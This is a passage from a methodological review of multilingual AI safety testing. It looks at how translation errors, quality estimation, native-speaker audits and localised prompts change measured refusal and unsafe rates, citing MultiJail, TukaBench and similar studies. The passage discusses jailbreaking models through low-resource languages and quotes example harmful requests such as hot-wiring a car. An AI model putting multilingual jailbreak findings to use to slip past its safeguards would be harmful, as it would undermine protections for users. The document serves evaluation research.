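A team that cannot afford to edit every translation can use quality estimation to choose which ones a person reads. The team sends translations that score below a set threshold to an editor and uses the rest unedited. At 4 cents a word, a 20-word prompt costs 80 cents to edit, so editing 30% of the 2,700 prompts costs $648, compared with $2,160 for all of them.

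The value of this method depends on whether the software flags the prompts that have lost their harmful intent. Suppose that 270 of the 2,700 translations have lost it, and that the software flags 30% of all translations, including 60% of those 270. Editors then see 162 of the damaged prompts, and the other 108 stay in the test. If the software's scores were unrelated to lost intent, editors would see about 81, the same as with a random 30% of the translations.

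Automatic quality scores might well miss such errors. General-purpose software could easily give the softened jury prompt a high score, since only one word is missing. The scores also appear to be only weakly related to safety results.

*LangMark* (2025), a dataset for testing models that correct machine translations automatically, treats deciding whether to edit a segment as a separate classification problem. A model that makes a few accurate edits can score better on it than one that finds more of the errors but corrects them differently from a human editor. A safety tester should prefer the model that finds more errors, because an unnecessary edit costs 80 cents, while a missed error can leave a mislabelled prompt in the test. This is a reason to set the threshold high and accept many false alarms.

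Quality estimation can also highlight suspect words instead of selecting whole prompts. QE4PE tested professional editing with several kinds of highlights and with none, and estimated how far the highlights biased the editing. Safety prompts pose a further difficulty, because if the machine has dropped the word "fake", the translation contains no wrong word to highlight.

Whichever method the team uses to flag prompts, an editor can read a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example above, 108 of the 1,890 unflagged translations are damaged, so a sample of 100 would contain about six. Reading the sample would cost about $80 and give the team a rough estimate of how many damaged prompts remain in the test.

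## Refusal rates on machine and human translations of the same prompts

A few damaged prompts in a test set may hardly change the refusal rate. Their effect depends on how many there are and how differently the model treats them, but it can't exceed their share of the set. If 2% of the prompts are damaged, for example, the refusal rate can change by at most 2 percentage points.

### How far correction can move the rate

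Suppose that translation has altered the meaning of a share *e* of the prompts. The model refuses the altered prompts at the rate *r_e* and the sound ones at the rate *r_c*. The refusal rate on the raw machine translations is then

(1 − *e*) × *r_c* + *e* × *r_e*.

An editor now repairs every altered prompt. If the model refuses the repaired prompts as often as the others, the refusal rate becomes *r_c*, so correction has changed it by

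*e* × (*r_c* − *r_e*).

For example, if translation alters the meaning of 11% of the prompts, and the model refuses 95% of sound prompts but only 60% of altered ones, correcting the altered prompts raises the refusal rate by 0.11 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.0385, or 3.9 percentage points.

The change in the refusal rate can never exceed *e*. Repairing 11% of the prompts moves the rate by at most 11 points, even if the model refuses every repaired prompt and none of the altered ones. This limit holds even if the repaired prompts differ from the rest, because the editor has still changed only 11% of the set. Requests full of slang, for instance, may be both harder to translate and more likely to draw a refusal. In that case, *r_c* should be the refusal rate on the repaired prompts alone.

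The same reasoning can quickly show whether bad translation could explain a gap in unsafe rates between languages. If a model's unsafe rate is 20 points higher in Bengali than in English, translation errors can explain the whole gap only if they affect at least a fifth of the Bengali prompts.

The limit is less useful after a full edit, which may change the style of nearly every prompt and so bring *e* close to 100%. The effect then depends on how sensitive the model is to style. Many models can also give a different response each time they receive the same prompt, so a tester who compares two versions of a prompt should turn off this randomness or run each version several times.

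### What each kind of error does to the score

Translation errors do not all push the refusal rate in the same direction.

| Error | Example | Likely effect on refusal rate | Likely effect on unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent softened | "Hotwire a car" becomes "start a car" | Falls | Falls |
| Text garbled | The sentence no longer makes sense | Falls, unless the judge counts irrelevant replies as refusals | Usually falls |
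| Harm added | "Make up a story" becomes "forge a document" | Rises | Usually falls |
| Register changed | Slang becomes formal language | Unclear | Unclear |

The car example comes from the rating guide in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), under which such a translation scores only 2 or 3 out of 5, even if its grammar is perfect. A model that explains how to start a car has neither refused nor done harm, so the softened prompt lowers both the refusal rate and the unsafe rate. The unsafe rate can rise instead if the judge assesses replies against the English prompt and counts any helpful reply as a failure.

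Garbled text usually produces an irrelevant reply or a request for clarification. It can also make a model less safe if enough of the meaning survives for the model to help but not enough for it to detect the danger. A translation that makes a prompt more harmful has the opposite effect to one that softens it, as may have happened with the German "forged article" in M-ALERT. Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict when the register changes, because a formal request might sound like a professional enquiry or might sound more deliberate than a casual one.

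If a machine softens 15 of 300 prompts and makes another 15 sound more harmful, the effects on refusals can cancel out, and the overall refusal rate may barely change when an editor repairs all 30. A small difference in refusal rates between machine and human translations is therefore weak evidence that the machine translations are accurate, and the rate for one harm category could still be badly wrong.

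### The 2023 comparison

Deng and colleagues made the most direct comparison when they built MultiJail. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on their human translations and on machine translations of the same prompts. The average unsafe rate across the nine languages was 10.19% with human translation and 11.15% with machine translation. They concluded that machine translation is good enough for an attacker to get around a model's safeguards.

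Each average covers 315 × 9 = 2,835 responses, so the difference is about 27 unsafe responses (316 against 289). If all the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.1019 × 0.8981 + 0.1115 × 0.8885) / 2,835] ≈ 0.0082,

or 0.82 points. The observed difference of 0.96 points is only 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the result is compatible with no effect but not with a large one on the average.

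In another experiment, Deng and colleagues kept the human translations and changed only the setting that controls randomness in the model's responses. The average unsafe rate rose by 1.25 points, more than the difference between human and machine translation.

An average can also hide a large effect in one language. If all 27 extra unsafe responses had been in Bengali, for example, the Bengali rate would have risen by 8.6 points.

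Paired data would make the comparison much more informative. Both versions of each prompt contain the same request, so an analyst can ignore the pairs that received the same label and count those whose labels differ. Suppose that 40 prompts drew an unsafe response only in machine translation and 13 only in human translation. The difference is still 27, but its standard error is about √(40 + 13) ≈ 7.3 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the counts were 200 and 173, the standard error would be about 19 prompts, and chance could plausibly explain the difference. A careful analysis would also account for the same 315 requests recurring in all nine languages.

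Pairing also identifies which prompts changed. A native speaker could read the 53 pairs in the first example and judge how many differ because of a translation error. That would show whether human checking corrected the test or only varied its wording.

### The 2026 comparison with native speakers

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, report a much larger difference. In conversations with several commercial models, the rate of harmful responses was 59.8% with automatic translations and 75.8% with native speakers. They attribute the increase to better translation, but the native speakers did more than correct translations, and the rate also rose by 15.3 points in English, which needed no translation.

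The gain in English is a rough estimate of what human involvement added apart from translation. Subtracting it from the gain in each of the other languages gives an estimate of the effect of better translation.

| Language | Automatic | Native speakers | Gain in points | Gain minus English gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.3 | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.0 | 4.7 |
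| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.7 | −2.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.3 | −3.0 |
| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | 1.0 | −14.3 |

Only Afrikaans gained more than English. The average for the four African languages is −3.8 points, so the study provides little evidence that better translation raised the rate.

It does not rule out such an effect either. The subtraction assumes that human involvement adds the same number of points in every language, which may be wrong if the models are much weaker in isiZulu than in English. The rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, a spread about four times the gain for that language, and the Swahili figure comes from one person. The results for individual models rest on only 9 to 26 conversations per language.

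The two conditions also seem to cover different models. The automatic rates fit an average over all seven models in the study, with 55 conversations each (the Swahili rate, for instance, is exactly 240 out of 385). The native speakers used only three of the models. The English comparison has the same mismatch, so the subtraction removes some of the resulting bias, but not differences between models that vary by language.

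The overall figures are uncertain too. The simple average of the five rates for native speakers is 72.1%, so the 75.8% must weight some languages more than others. The paper's conclusion gives different overall figures, 77.08% for native speakers and 59.5% for automatic translation.

Marx and Dunaiski give another argument that translation quality matters. They translated the prompts back into English and scored their similarity to the originals, and the scores correlated strongly with the rate of harmful responses (*r* = 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the similarity metric). But isiXhosa and isiZulu, which had the lowest scores and the lowest rates of harmful responses, also have the least text on the web. If the models understood these languages less well, the same pattern would appear even with perfect translations.

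The study could understate the importance of translation because Marx and Dunaiski kept only machine translations that scored at least one standard deviation above the average on all three measures of similarity. These translations were unusually good, so native speakers had less to improve than in an ordinary test set.

### Partial checks on newer models

No published study appears to have compared raw machine translations with human corrections of the same single prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from teams that dropped doubtful translations and recalculated their results.

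Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. They recorded whether the model agreed to fetch the page and, if it did, whether its answer was harmful. Language models translated the requests, and other language models checked whether the translations kept the meaning and harmful intent.

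On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests, and the rate in Igbo was 27.5 points higher. The gap fell to 23.3 points when Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, so the doubtful translations account for about 4 points of it. The same kind of filtering changed the share of harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili by no more than 2.5 points.

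*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 English prompts and their machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but 6.7% to 10.7% of its responses in the other languages were unsafe, depending on the language. Keeping only prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed had a similarly small effect, changing the rate for a language by at most 2.4 points, or about two responses out of 75.

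Filtering removes requests from the test instead of correcting them. The remaining requests may be simpler, and the model may treat them differently for that reason. Filters can also miss prompts that were softened in translation. If two translation systems both drop the word "fake", a filter that compares their outputs can miss the omission, and so can a language model that checks translations.

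*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studied models in five Indian languages. Native speakers reviewed a small sample of the prompts for lost intent, which quality-estimation software does not measure.

Some teams already have most of what they need for a proper comparison. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate to put 440 harmful English prompts into eight languages. Native speakers reviewed every translation and rewrote those that had the wrong meaning. A team in this position could run both the raw and corrected versions of the rewritten prompts and compare their refusal rates. The unchanged prompts would need to be run only once.

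Such a test does not need many prompts. In the example with an 11% error rate, 33 of 300 prompts have an altered meaning. If the responses to the two versions are independent, the model would refuse about 12 or 13 of these prompts only in the corrected version and about one only in the uncorrected version. That difference is about three standard errors. An analyst who compared the overall refusal rates of 91% and 95% without pairing the prompts would find a difference of less than two standard errors and might dismiss it as chance.

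Even when the prompts have been corrected, translating the responses can introduce errors. Hawkins and colleagues translated responses back into English before judging them, and checked 100 of these translations in each language. Between 91% and 99% were accurate in six languages, but only 74% were in Irish and Tagalog. Errors in 26% of the translations could move the measured refusal rate by up to 26 points. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because a refusal is usually recognisable even in a poor translation.

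### When a failure to understand looks like safety

A model that misunderstands a harmful request often gives a harmless response. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". In their tests on AfriGuard, the judge uses this label when a response avoids harm only because it is incoherent, incomplete, irrelevant, in the wrong language or based on a misunderstanding, and it labels clear refusals separately. They found many such cases in African languages and warn that measuring refusals without considering the quality of the language may overestimate safety.

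Their scores suggest that the problem is much smaller for a strong model. On a scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 for safety in African languages and 98.8 in English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0, and its language quality score was 8.4 in African languages and 74.1 in English. The judge, another OpenAI model, gave no credit to responses that were harmless only because they were incoherent. Giving credit for them would have raised Llama's safety scores in the languages it handles worst. In a check covering Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

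Excluding invalid responses can reverse which language appears less safe, as an older result shows. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training, on their human-translated prompts. It gave unsafe responses to 57% of the English prompts and 23% of the Bengali ones, but 75% of its Bengali responses were invalid. Among valid responses, 60% were unsafe in English and 93% in Bengali. Native speakers had translated the prompts, so the invalid responses are more likely due to the model's poor Bengali than to bad translation.

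Small models still have this problem. Nawal and colleagues ran automated audits of harmless responses from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were language failures, in which the response either cited difficulty with the language or was generic, confused or incoherent. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" could count a response that cites language difficulty as a refusal.

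The type of prompt also matters. Gaikwad left requests for copyrighted text out of the results because Llama could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The lower rate in Yoruba would have reflected this lack of ability, which better translation of the prompts would not have changed.

Marx and Dunaiski found a related pattern when they sent models single machine-translated prompts. Language significantly affected the split between harmful, harmless and unrelated responses. When they combined the harmless and unrelated responses, language no longer had a significant effect on the harmful share (*p* = 0.089), so its clearest effect was on whether the model gave a relevant answer.

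Correcting garbled prompts can raise both the refusal rate and the unsafe rate. Suppose 30 of 300 machine-translated prompts produce irrelevant replies. After correction, the model refuses 20 of them and gives harmful help on 10. The refusal rate rises by 6.7 percentage points and the unsafe rate by 3.3. A tester who reports only the unsafe rate would conclude that the model is less safe on the human-corrected translations, although the raw translations had hidden part of its behaviour. If the model barely knows the language, correction may change neither rate, because the model cannot understand the corrected prompts either.

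### What benign control prompts can reveal

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts in Swahili and 100 similarly worded benign controls, all machine-translated without human editing.

| Response | Harmful prompts | Benign controls |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 55 | 2 |
| Relevant help | 15 | 68 |
| Irrelevant reply | 30 | 30 |

The model gives irrelevant replies to harmful prompts and controls equally often, so the 30 irrelevant replies to harmful prompts are probably failures to understand. It therefore makes sense to exclude them, which gives a refusal rate of 55/70, or 79%. If only three of the controls had produced irrelevant replies, deliberate evasion would be more likely.

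A native speaker can then correct all 200 prompts. If irrelevant replies to the controls fall from 30 to 10, bad translation probably caused about 20 of the original 30. The other 10 may come from the model's limited Swahili.

AfriGuard suits this purpose because its safe and unsafe prompts share a setting, so a difference in the responses is less likely to come from the topic alone. The wording can still differ a lot, and a model may understand a plain question about registering a charity but not a request full of technical terms for fraud.

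Controls can also rule out a general increase in a model's compliance. Nawal and colleagues replaced their harmful requests with harmless requests to summarise a page. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The models already fetched nearly every harmless page in English, so the increase means they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

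Hawkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, complied with fewer harmful requests after additional training on harmless data. It also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged its general ability. If they had tested only harmful prompts, the drop in compliance would have looked like an improvement in safety.

Benign controls are much less help with prompts softened in translation. If "hotwire a car" becomes "start a car", the model can answer both the softened prompt and its control well, and neither response looks like a failure to understand. A tester with little money for checking could start with pairs where the model gave similar helpful answers to both prompts, because the harmful prompt may have lost its harmful intent.

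## Native-speaker audits of translated prompts already in use

A more direct way to find softened prompts is to have a native speaker read each translation alongside the English original. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues did this for three of the languages in MultiJail, a prompt set that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate in 2023. Zhang's team also ran the whole set on 61 configurations of commercial models, which let them check whether models handled the badly translated prompts differently from the rest.

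### What the readers found in MultiJail

Three outside researchers, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, each rated the 315 translations in their own language on a scale from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 (4.2%) scored 1 or 2 and another 66 had notable problems, for a total of 11%. For example, the Bengali translation turned a request to "hot-wire a car" into a question about how to warm one.

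Deng and colleagues aimed for a pass rate that allows about nine faulty prompts per language. The audit found an average of 13 poor translations per language, or 35 counting those with notable problems. Errors like the warmed car look typical of machine translation, though a hurried translator who did not know American slang could also make them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses MultiJail as a test, describes the MultiJail prompts as manually verified by native speakers.

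The 11% may be a little high. Under the rating guide, readers had to choose the lower score when unsure and mark down formal translations of casual prompts, so some of the 66 may have lost only their slang. Each language also had only one reader, so we can't tell how far a second reader would have agreed.

### An equation for separating the causes

A bad translation affects a refusal test only if models respond to it differently. Raw rates cannot show this, because a model may do worse in Bengali on every prompt, however good the translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the test takers are models, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i*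 in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(*α_i* × [(*θ_j* + *δ_jL*) − (*β_i* + *γ_L* + *τ_iL*)]).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ_j* | How safe the model is in general |
| *δ_jL* | How much safer (or less safe) this model is in the language than in English |
| *β_i* | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| *γ_L* | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
| *τ_iL* | The gap: extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
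| *α_i* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The function σ turns the result into a probability. A result of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −2 becomes 12%.

In an invented example, a model has a general safety of 2, a prompt has a hardness of −1, and *α* is 1. In English the result is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the model should respond safely 95% of the time. In Bengali the model's safety falls by 0.3 and the prompt's hardness rises by 0.5, so the result is (2 − 0.3) − (−1 + 0.5) = 2.2, or 90%. If the model actually responds safely only half the time, which corresponds to a result of 0, the gap for that prompt in Bengali is 2.2.

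Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the cheaper versions, at up to four randomness settings. Each configuration of model and setting answered each prompt ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million responses. The real estimates pool all the configurations. The gaps seem to be real features of the data, since estimates from two halves of it correlated at 0.90.

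A hard language and a set of hard prompts would look the same in the equation unless some values were assumed in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed their gaps were close to zero. This assumption limits what the gaps can reveal about translation. If a translator had weakened every Bengali prompt to the same degree, the equation would assign the change to the language term *γ*, and the gaps would stay small. A large gap means that a prompt is unusual for its language.

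Zhang and colleagues tested their method for choosing fixed points on simulated data. When 10% of the prompts had gaps in the same direction, almost none of the 40 chosen prompts (0.5%) had one. When half of the prompts had gaps, so did 60% of the chosen ones, which is worse than picking at random. The method should therefore work with the share of bad translations found in MultiJail, but not when a problem affects most of a set.

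### Why a large average gap explains so little

Translations rated 1 or 2 had an average gap of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. If models handle a prompt with the average *α* of 2.72 safely 95% of the time, a gap of 0.125 lowers that rate to 93%, and a gap of 0.582 lowers it to 80%.

Yet translation quality, as measured by automatic scores, explained only about 1% of the variance in the gaps (a correlation of about −0.10). The gaps correlated even more weakly with the native speakers' ratings, at −0.010.

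Both results can hold because a few prompts produced most of the average. Six of the 40 poor translations were among the 50 translations with the largest gaps:

| English request | Language | What the translation asks | Gap | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wire a car | Bengali | How to warm a car | 8.20 | 43% |
| Sell drugs to children | Bengali | Which medicine is most profitable to sell to children | 5.19 | 70% |
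| Hot-wire a car | Chinese | How to start a car by connecting wires | 2.41 | 88% |
| "Roofie" (drug) someone's drink | Chinese | How to secretly drink someone's drink | 1.80 | 91% |
| "Roofie" someone's drink | Bengali | How to drink someone's drink | 1.67 | 94% |
| Nuke a country | Bengali | Which country to let build nuclear weapons | 1.33 | 69% |

These six gaps add up to 20.6. All 40 add up to 40 × 0.582 = 23.3, so the other 34 average about 0.08, slightly less than the average for good translations. Most poor translations therefore had no clear effect, or had effects that cancelled out.

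Poor translations are also rare. Among the 879 translations that scored either 1–2 or 4–5, they make up a share *p* of 4.6%, and their average gap is *d* = 0.457 larger. Judging from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for groups of gaps, the standard deviation *s* is about 1. The share of the variance that the difference between poor and good translations can explain is then

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*² / *s*² = 0.046 × 0.954 × 0.457² / 1 ≈ 0.9%.

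The correlations are even lower for the native speakers' ratings because these correlations compare ranks. The very large gap for the Bengali hot-wire prompt therefore counts only as the largest, regardless of how far it exceeds the others.

The effect on the overall score is small too. If someone corrected the four Bengali prompts in the table and every model then responded safely every time, the Bengali unsafe rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Correcting the two Chinese prompts would lower the Chinese rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

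The softened prompts drew more unsafe responses than expected, which is odd because advice on warming a car is harmless. The Bengali prompt still mentions the alarm, so some models may have treated it as a request for help stealing the car and complied. The judge may also have misclassified harmless advice as help with theft. The table includes only translations with large positive gaps, so it leaves out any softened prompt that made models look safer.

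Mistranslation may not be the main problem with the hot-wire prompt. Its gap in Thai was 7.92, almost as large as in Bengali, although the Thai reader did not rate the translation as poor. The gap was also above 5 in Swahili, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. The translators may all have softened the phrase somewhat, which the rating guide allows for a score of 3. Alternatively, models may associate the English slang with theft but treat an accurate description in another language as a question about car repair.

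The finding that gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft also depends largely on this one prompt. Among the 100 largest positive gaps, the 18 that involve theft average 4.02, the highest of any category. At least eight of those are the hot-wire prompt in different languages. Without these eight, the average falls to 2.1, close to the 2.17 for discrimination, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of a more abstract harm with smaller gaps.

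### Quality scores and safety scores

Zhang and colleagues compared MultiJail prompts within each language and found that better translations drew slightly safer responses, with correlations of 0.05 for the native speakers' ratings and between 0.11 and 0.21 for two of the automatic scores. Marx and Dunaiski found a strong link between better translation and more harmful responses, but they compared averages for whole languages. The comparison within languages is better evidence about translation because differences in how well the models handle each language cannot produce its result.

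Automatic scores are a weak substitute for native speakers. Zhang and colleagues compared four such scores with native speakers' ratings, and the average correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and only 0.09 in Chinese. Ratings from a single reader are noisy, which lowers these correlations, but a team that sends only low-scoring translations to an editor should still expect to miss many that a native speaker would reject.

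Translation also changes the difficulty of questions in tests unrelated to safety. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 small open models on translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. Dhar and colleagues recommend checking individual questions and retranslating or removing those whose difficulty shifts. The MultiJail audit suggests that retranslation would often change little, because most of the prompts with the largest gaps already had good translations.

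### Good translations with large gaps

Of the 50 MultiJail translations with the largest gaps, 30 had a perfect rating of 5. Native speakers examined these 30 and found cultural or conceptual differences in 12. In one, the user is wanted by the FBI and looking for a country without an extradition agreement with the United States. In another, the user wants a particular American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 also differed in tone despite the accurate wording, for instance by sounding less threatening or more formal.

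That leaves 18 of the 30 unexplained. The other 12 are also hard to interpret, because nobody examined a comparison group of well-translated prompts with small gaps. Many MultiJail prompts come from an American company's tests, so references to the FBI might be just as common among prompts with small gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe cultural differences only as a plausible contributor.

Using English as the reference language also affects which prompts stand out. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the equation with other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 prompts on average.

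Some of the difficulty lies in the English originals. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts (14%) as benign or mostly harmless from their wording. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that sensibly answers all 45 and refuses everything else has a refusal rate of 86%, even with perfect translation. The 14% is one model's opinion, and it includes prompts that could still be read as harmful. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, GPT-5.5 checked a different set of 500 English prompts and labelled only 4 benign and 15 ambiguous. The instructions probably differed, but MultiJail does seem to contain an unusual number of harmless requests for a safety test.

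### Models that fail most in English

English had the highest unsafe rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, the opposite of the usual pattern. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. They are versions of only six models, so the result is less widespread than the count suggests. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali responses.

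One explanation would be that translation weakened the prompts, making the models look safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues argue against this, partly because the GPT models received the same translations and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the GPT models gave so few unsafe responses in English that weaker prompts could hardly have lowered their rates, whereas Grok's rate could have dropped much more.

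Another check used part of XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Zhang and colleagues treat XSafety as written in English, but most of its English prompts are corrected machine translations from Chinese. That makes the check more persuasive than they suggest, because the English prompts didn't have the advantage of being the originals. However, eight of the Grok configurations no longer did worst in English, and eight GPT configurations now did.

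Failure to understand the prompts explains very little of Grok's result. Such failures occurred in 2.2% of its responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and excluding those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their study. AI judges can be biased between languages, and theirs disagreed more often about the prompts with the largest gaps. They chose the fixed points by a rule of thumb and tested only closed commercial models. They also cannot explain why some models are less safe in English.

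### What a spot check can show

Few teams have every translation checked. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) wanted to measure how much usefulness a model loses through safety training. For *Who Pays More for Safety?*, they had GPT-4o translate harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", into five languages. Native speakers rated 50 Korean and 50 Chinese translations from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved the meaning. The average was 4.76 in Korean and 4.78 in Chinese, and 41 of 50 received the top mark. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the translations preserve the original meaning.

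The reported averages and standard deviations fit three ratings of 3 in Korean, two in Chinese and none lower. If a fault means a rating of 1 or 2, as in the count of 40 for MultiJail, the readers found no faults in 50 prompts per language. To see what that allows, let *p* be the true share of faulty translations. The chance of finding none in 50 is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

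The fault rate across all the translations could therefore still be nearly 6% even if the sample contains no faults. Dividing 3 by the number of translations checked gives a rough estimate of this upper limit.

| Translations checked | Faults found | Highest fault rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

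A set with MultiJail's fault rate of 4.2% would have no faults in a check of 50 prompts about 11% of the time. It would have none in such checks in two languages only about 1% of the time, so the GPT-4o translations are probably better than MultiJail's. The comparison is not quite fair, since MultiJail contains more slang and its figure includes Bengali. The most damaging errors also differ, and in a set of harmless prompts the danger is a literal translation of "kill" that makes the request sound violent.

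The same arithmetic applies to a target like MultiJail's. To show with 95% confidence that more than 97% of 315 translations are sound, a checker would have to read 81 of them and find no faults.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) translated 7,745 questions into seven languages with Google Translate. A reviewer in each language apparently read 100 of them, and agreement with the translations averaged about 97%. Upadhyaya and Sikdar say this confirms that the translations are reliable. A fault rate of 3% would still mean about 230 faulty questions per language, and finding three faults in a sample of 100 is compatible with nearly 600. The average could also hide poor translations in one language, since six languages at 98% and one at 90% give almost the same figure.

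The fault rate also depends on what counts as a fault. When Nawal and colleagues had AI models check their translations, 202 of 296 Igbo requests passed every model's check on both meaning and harmful intent. On harmful intent alone, one of the models passed 93.6% to 100% of the requests in each of the lower-resource languages.

A team that already has responses from many models can use the gaps to decide which translations to read. The 50 MultiJail translations with the largest gaps included six of the 40 poor ones, while a random 50 would have included about two. Reading only those 50 would still have missed the other 34. The prompts with the largest negative gaps would also be worth reading, since some of them may be softened too.

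## Translated prompts compared with localised and natively written ones

An accurate translation of a prompt can still be a request that nobody in the target country would make. Several teams have tested whether models respond differently to prompts that fit the local context, but their studies differ in design, which determines what a difference in refusal rates means.

In a matched design, every request appears in both a translated and a localised version. The jury-duty request and its *Schöffe* version would be one pair. If the person who localised the prompt changed only the setting, any difference in results between the two versions comes from the setting.

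In an unmatched design, the native prompts are new requests, so their topics and difficulty also change. Suppose a model refuses 95% of blatant requests and 60% of borderline ones in every language. If 80% of the translated prompts are blatant, it refuses 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% of them. If only 40% of the native prompts are blatant, it refuses 74% of those, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from what the writers chose to ask.

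### The same requests in African settings

TukaBench allows both kinds of comparison because Akinode and colleagues included translated, adapted and newly written prompts. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover nine models and seven African languages (Grok-3 has no isiXhosa results). All three groups also have English versions, which for the translated prompts are the original JailbreakBench prompts.

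| Prompts | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | 92.4% | 74.2% |
| The same 100, adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| 343 new | 22.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% | 56.9% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded prompts make models more vulnerable and that tests using only translated prompts underestimate the risk in real use. In the African languages, adapting the prompts raised the average unsafe rate by 5.2 percentage points and lowered the refusal rate by 14.9 points.

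The English results complicate this conclusion. Adaptation raised the unsafe rate in English for all nine models, by 11.2 points overall, about twice as much as in the African languages. Translation can't explain that increase, so it must come from differences between the adapted and original prompts.

Akinode and colleagues say that the adapted prompts are usually richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them. For instance, the adapted prompt about cheating in Ugandan national exams asks which tactics schools use, which a journalist or a parent might also want to know. If many of the adapted prompts are milder in this way, models would answer more of them regardless of setting. In English, the median model answered ten more prompts out of 100 when they were adapted, so a fairly small number of milder prompts could account for the increase.

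The type of prompt affected whether the African languages or English looked less safe. The unsafe rate was 9.5 points higher in the African languages than in English on the translated prompts, 3.5 points higher on the adapted prompts and about 2 points lower on the new prompts. The refusal rate was lower in the African languages on all three sets, by 18, 17 and 13 points respectively.

The two measures diverge because many responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Akinode and colleagues label these "deflected" and mostly attribute them to models failing to understand the prompt. On the new prompts, models deflected 23% of the time in the African languages and 8% in English. But adaptation also raised the English share from about 2% to 7%. Since these models understand English well, some deflections are probably vague or evasive answers. The labels are also uncertain, because the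 AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 65% of sampled responses in African languages.

TukaBench also allows a matched comparison between the new prompts in the pure local language and versions mixed with English. On the mixed versions, GPT-4o's deflections fell by 8 points and its unsafe responses by 2, so its refusals rose by about 10. Refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rose by about 23 points. Testing only in the pure local language would therefore understate how often both models refuse when people mix languages.

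### American attacks in Korean settings

Lee and colleagues controlled the content of the localised prompts more tightly, changing only the local references. ROK-FORTRESS has 670 tasks in all four combinations of language and setting. Another 565 tasks have no local references, so they vary only by language. They tested 14 models, including four from South Korea.

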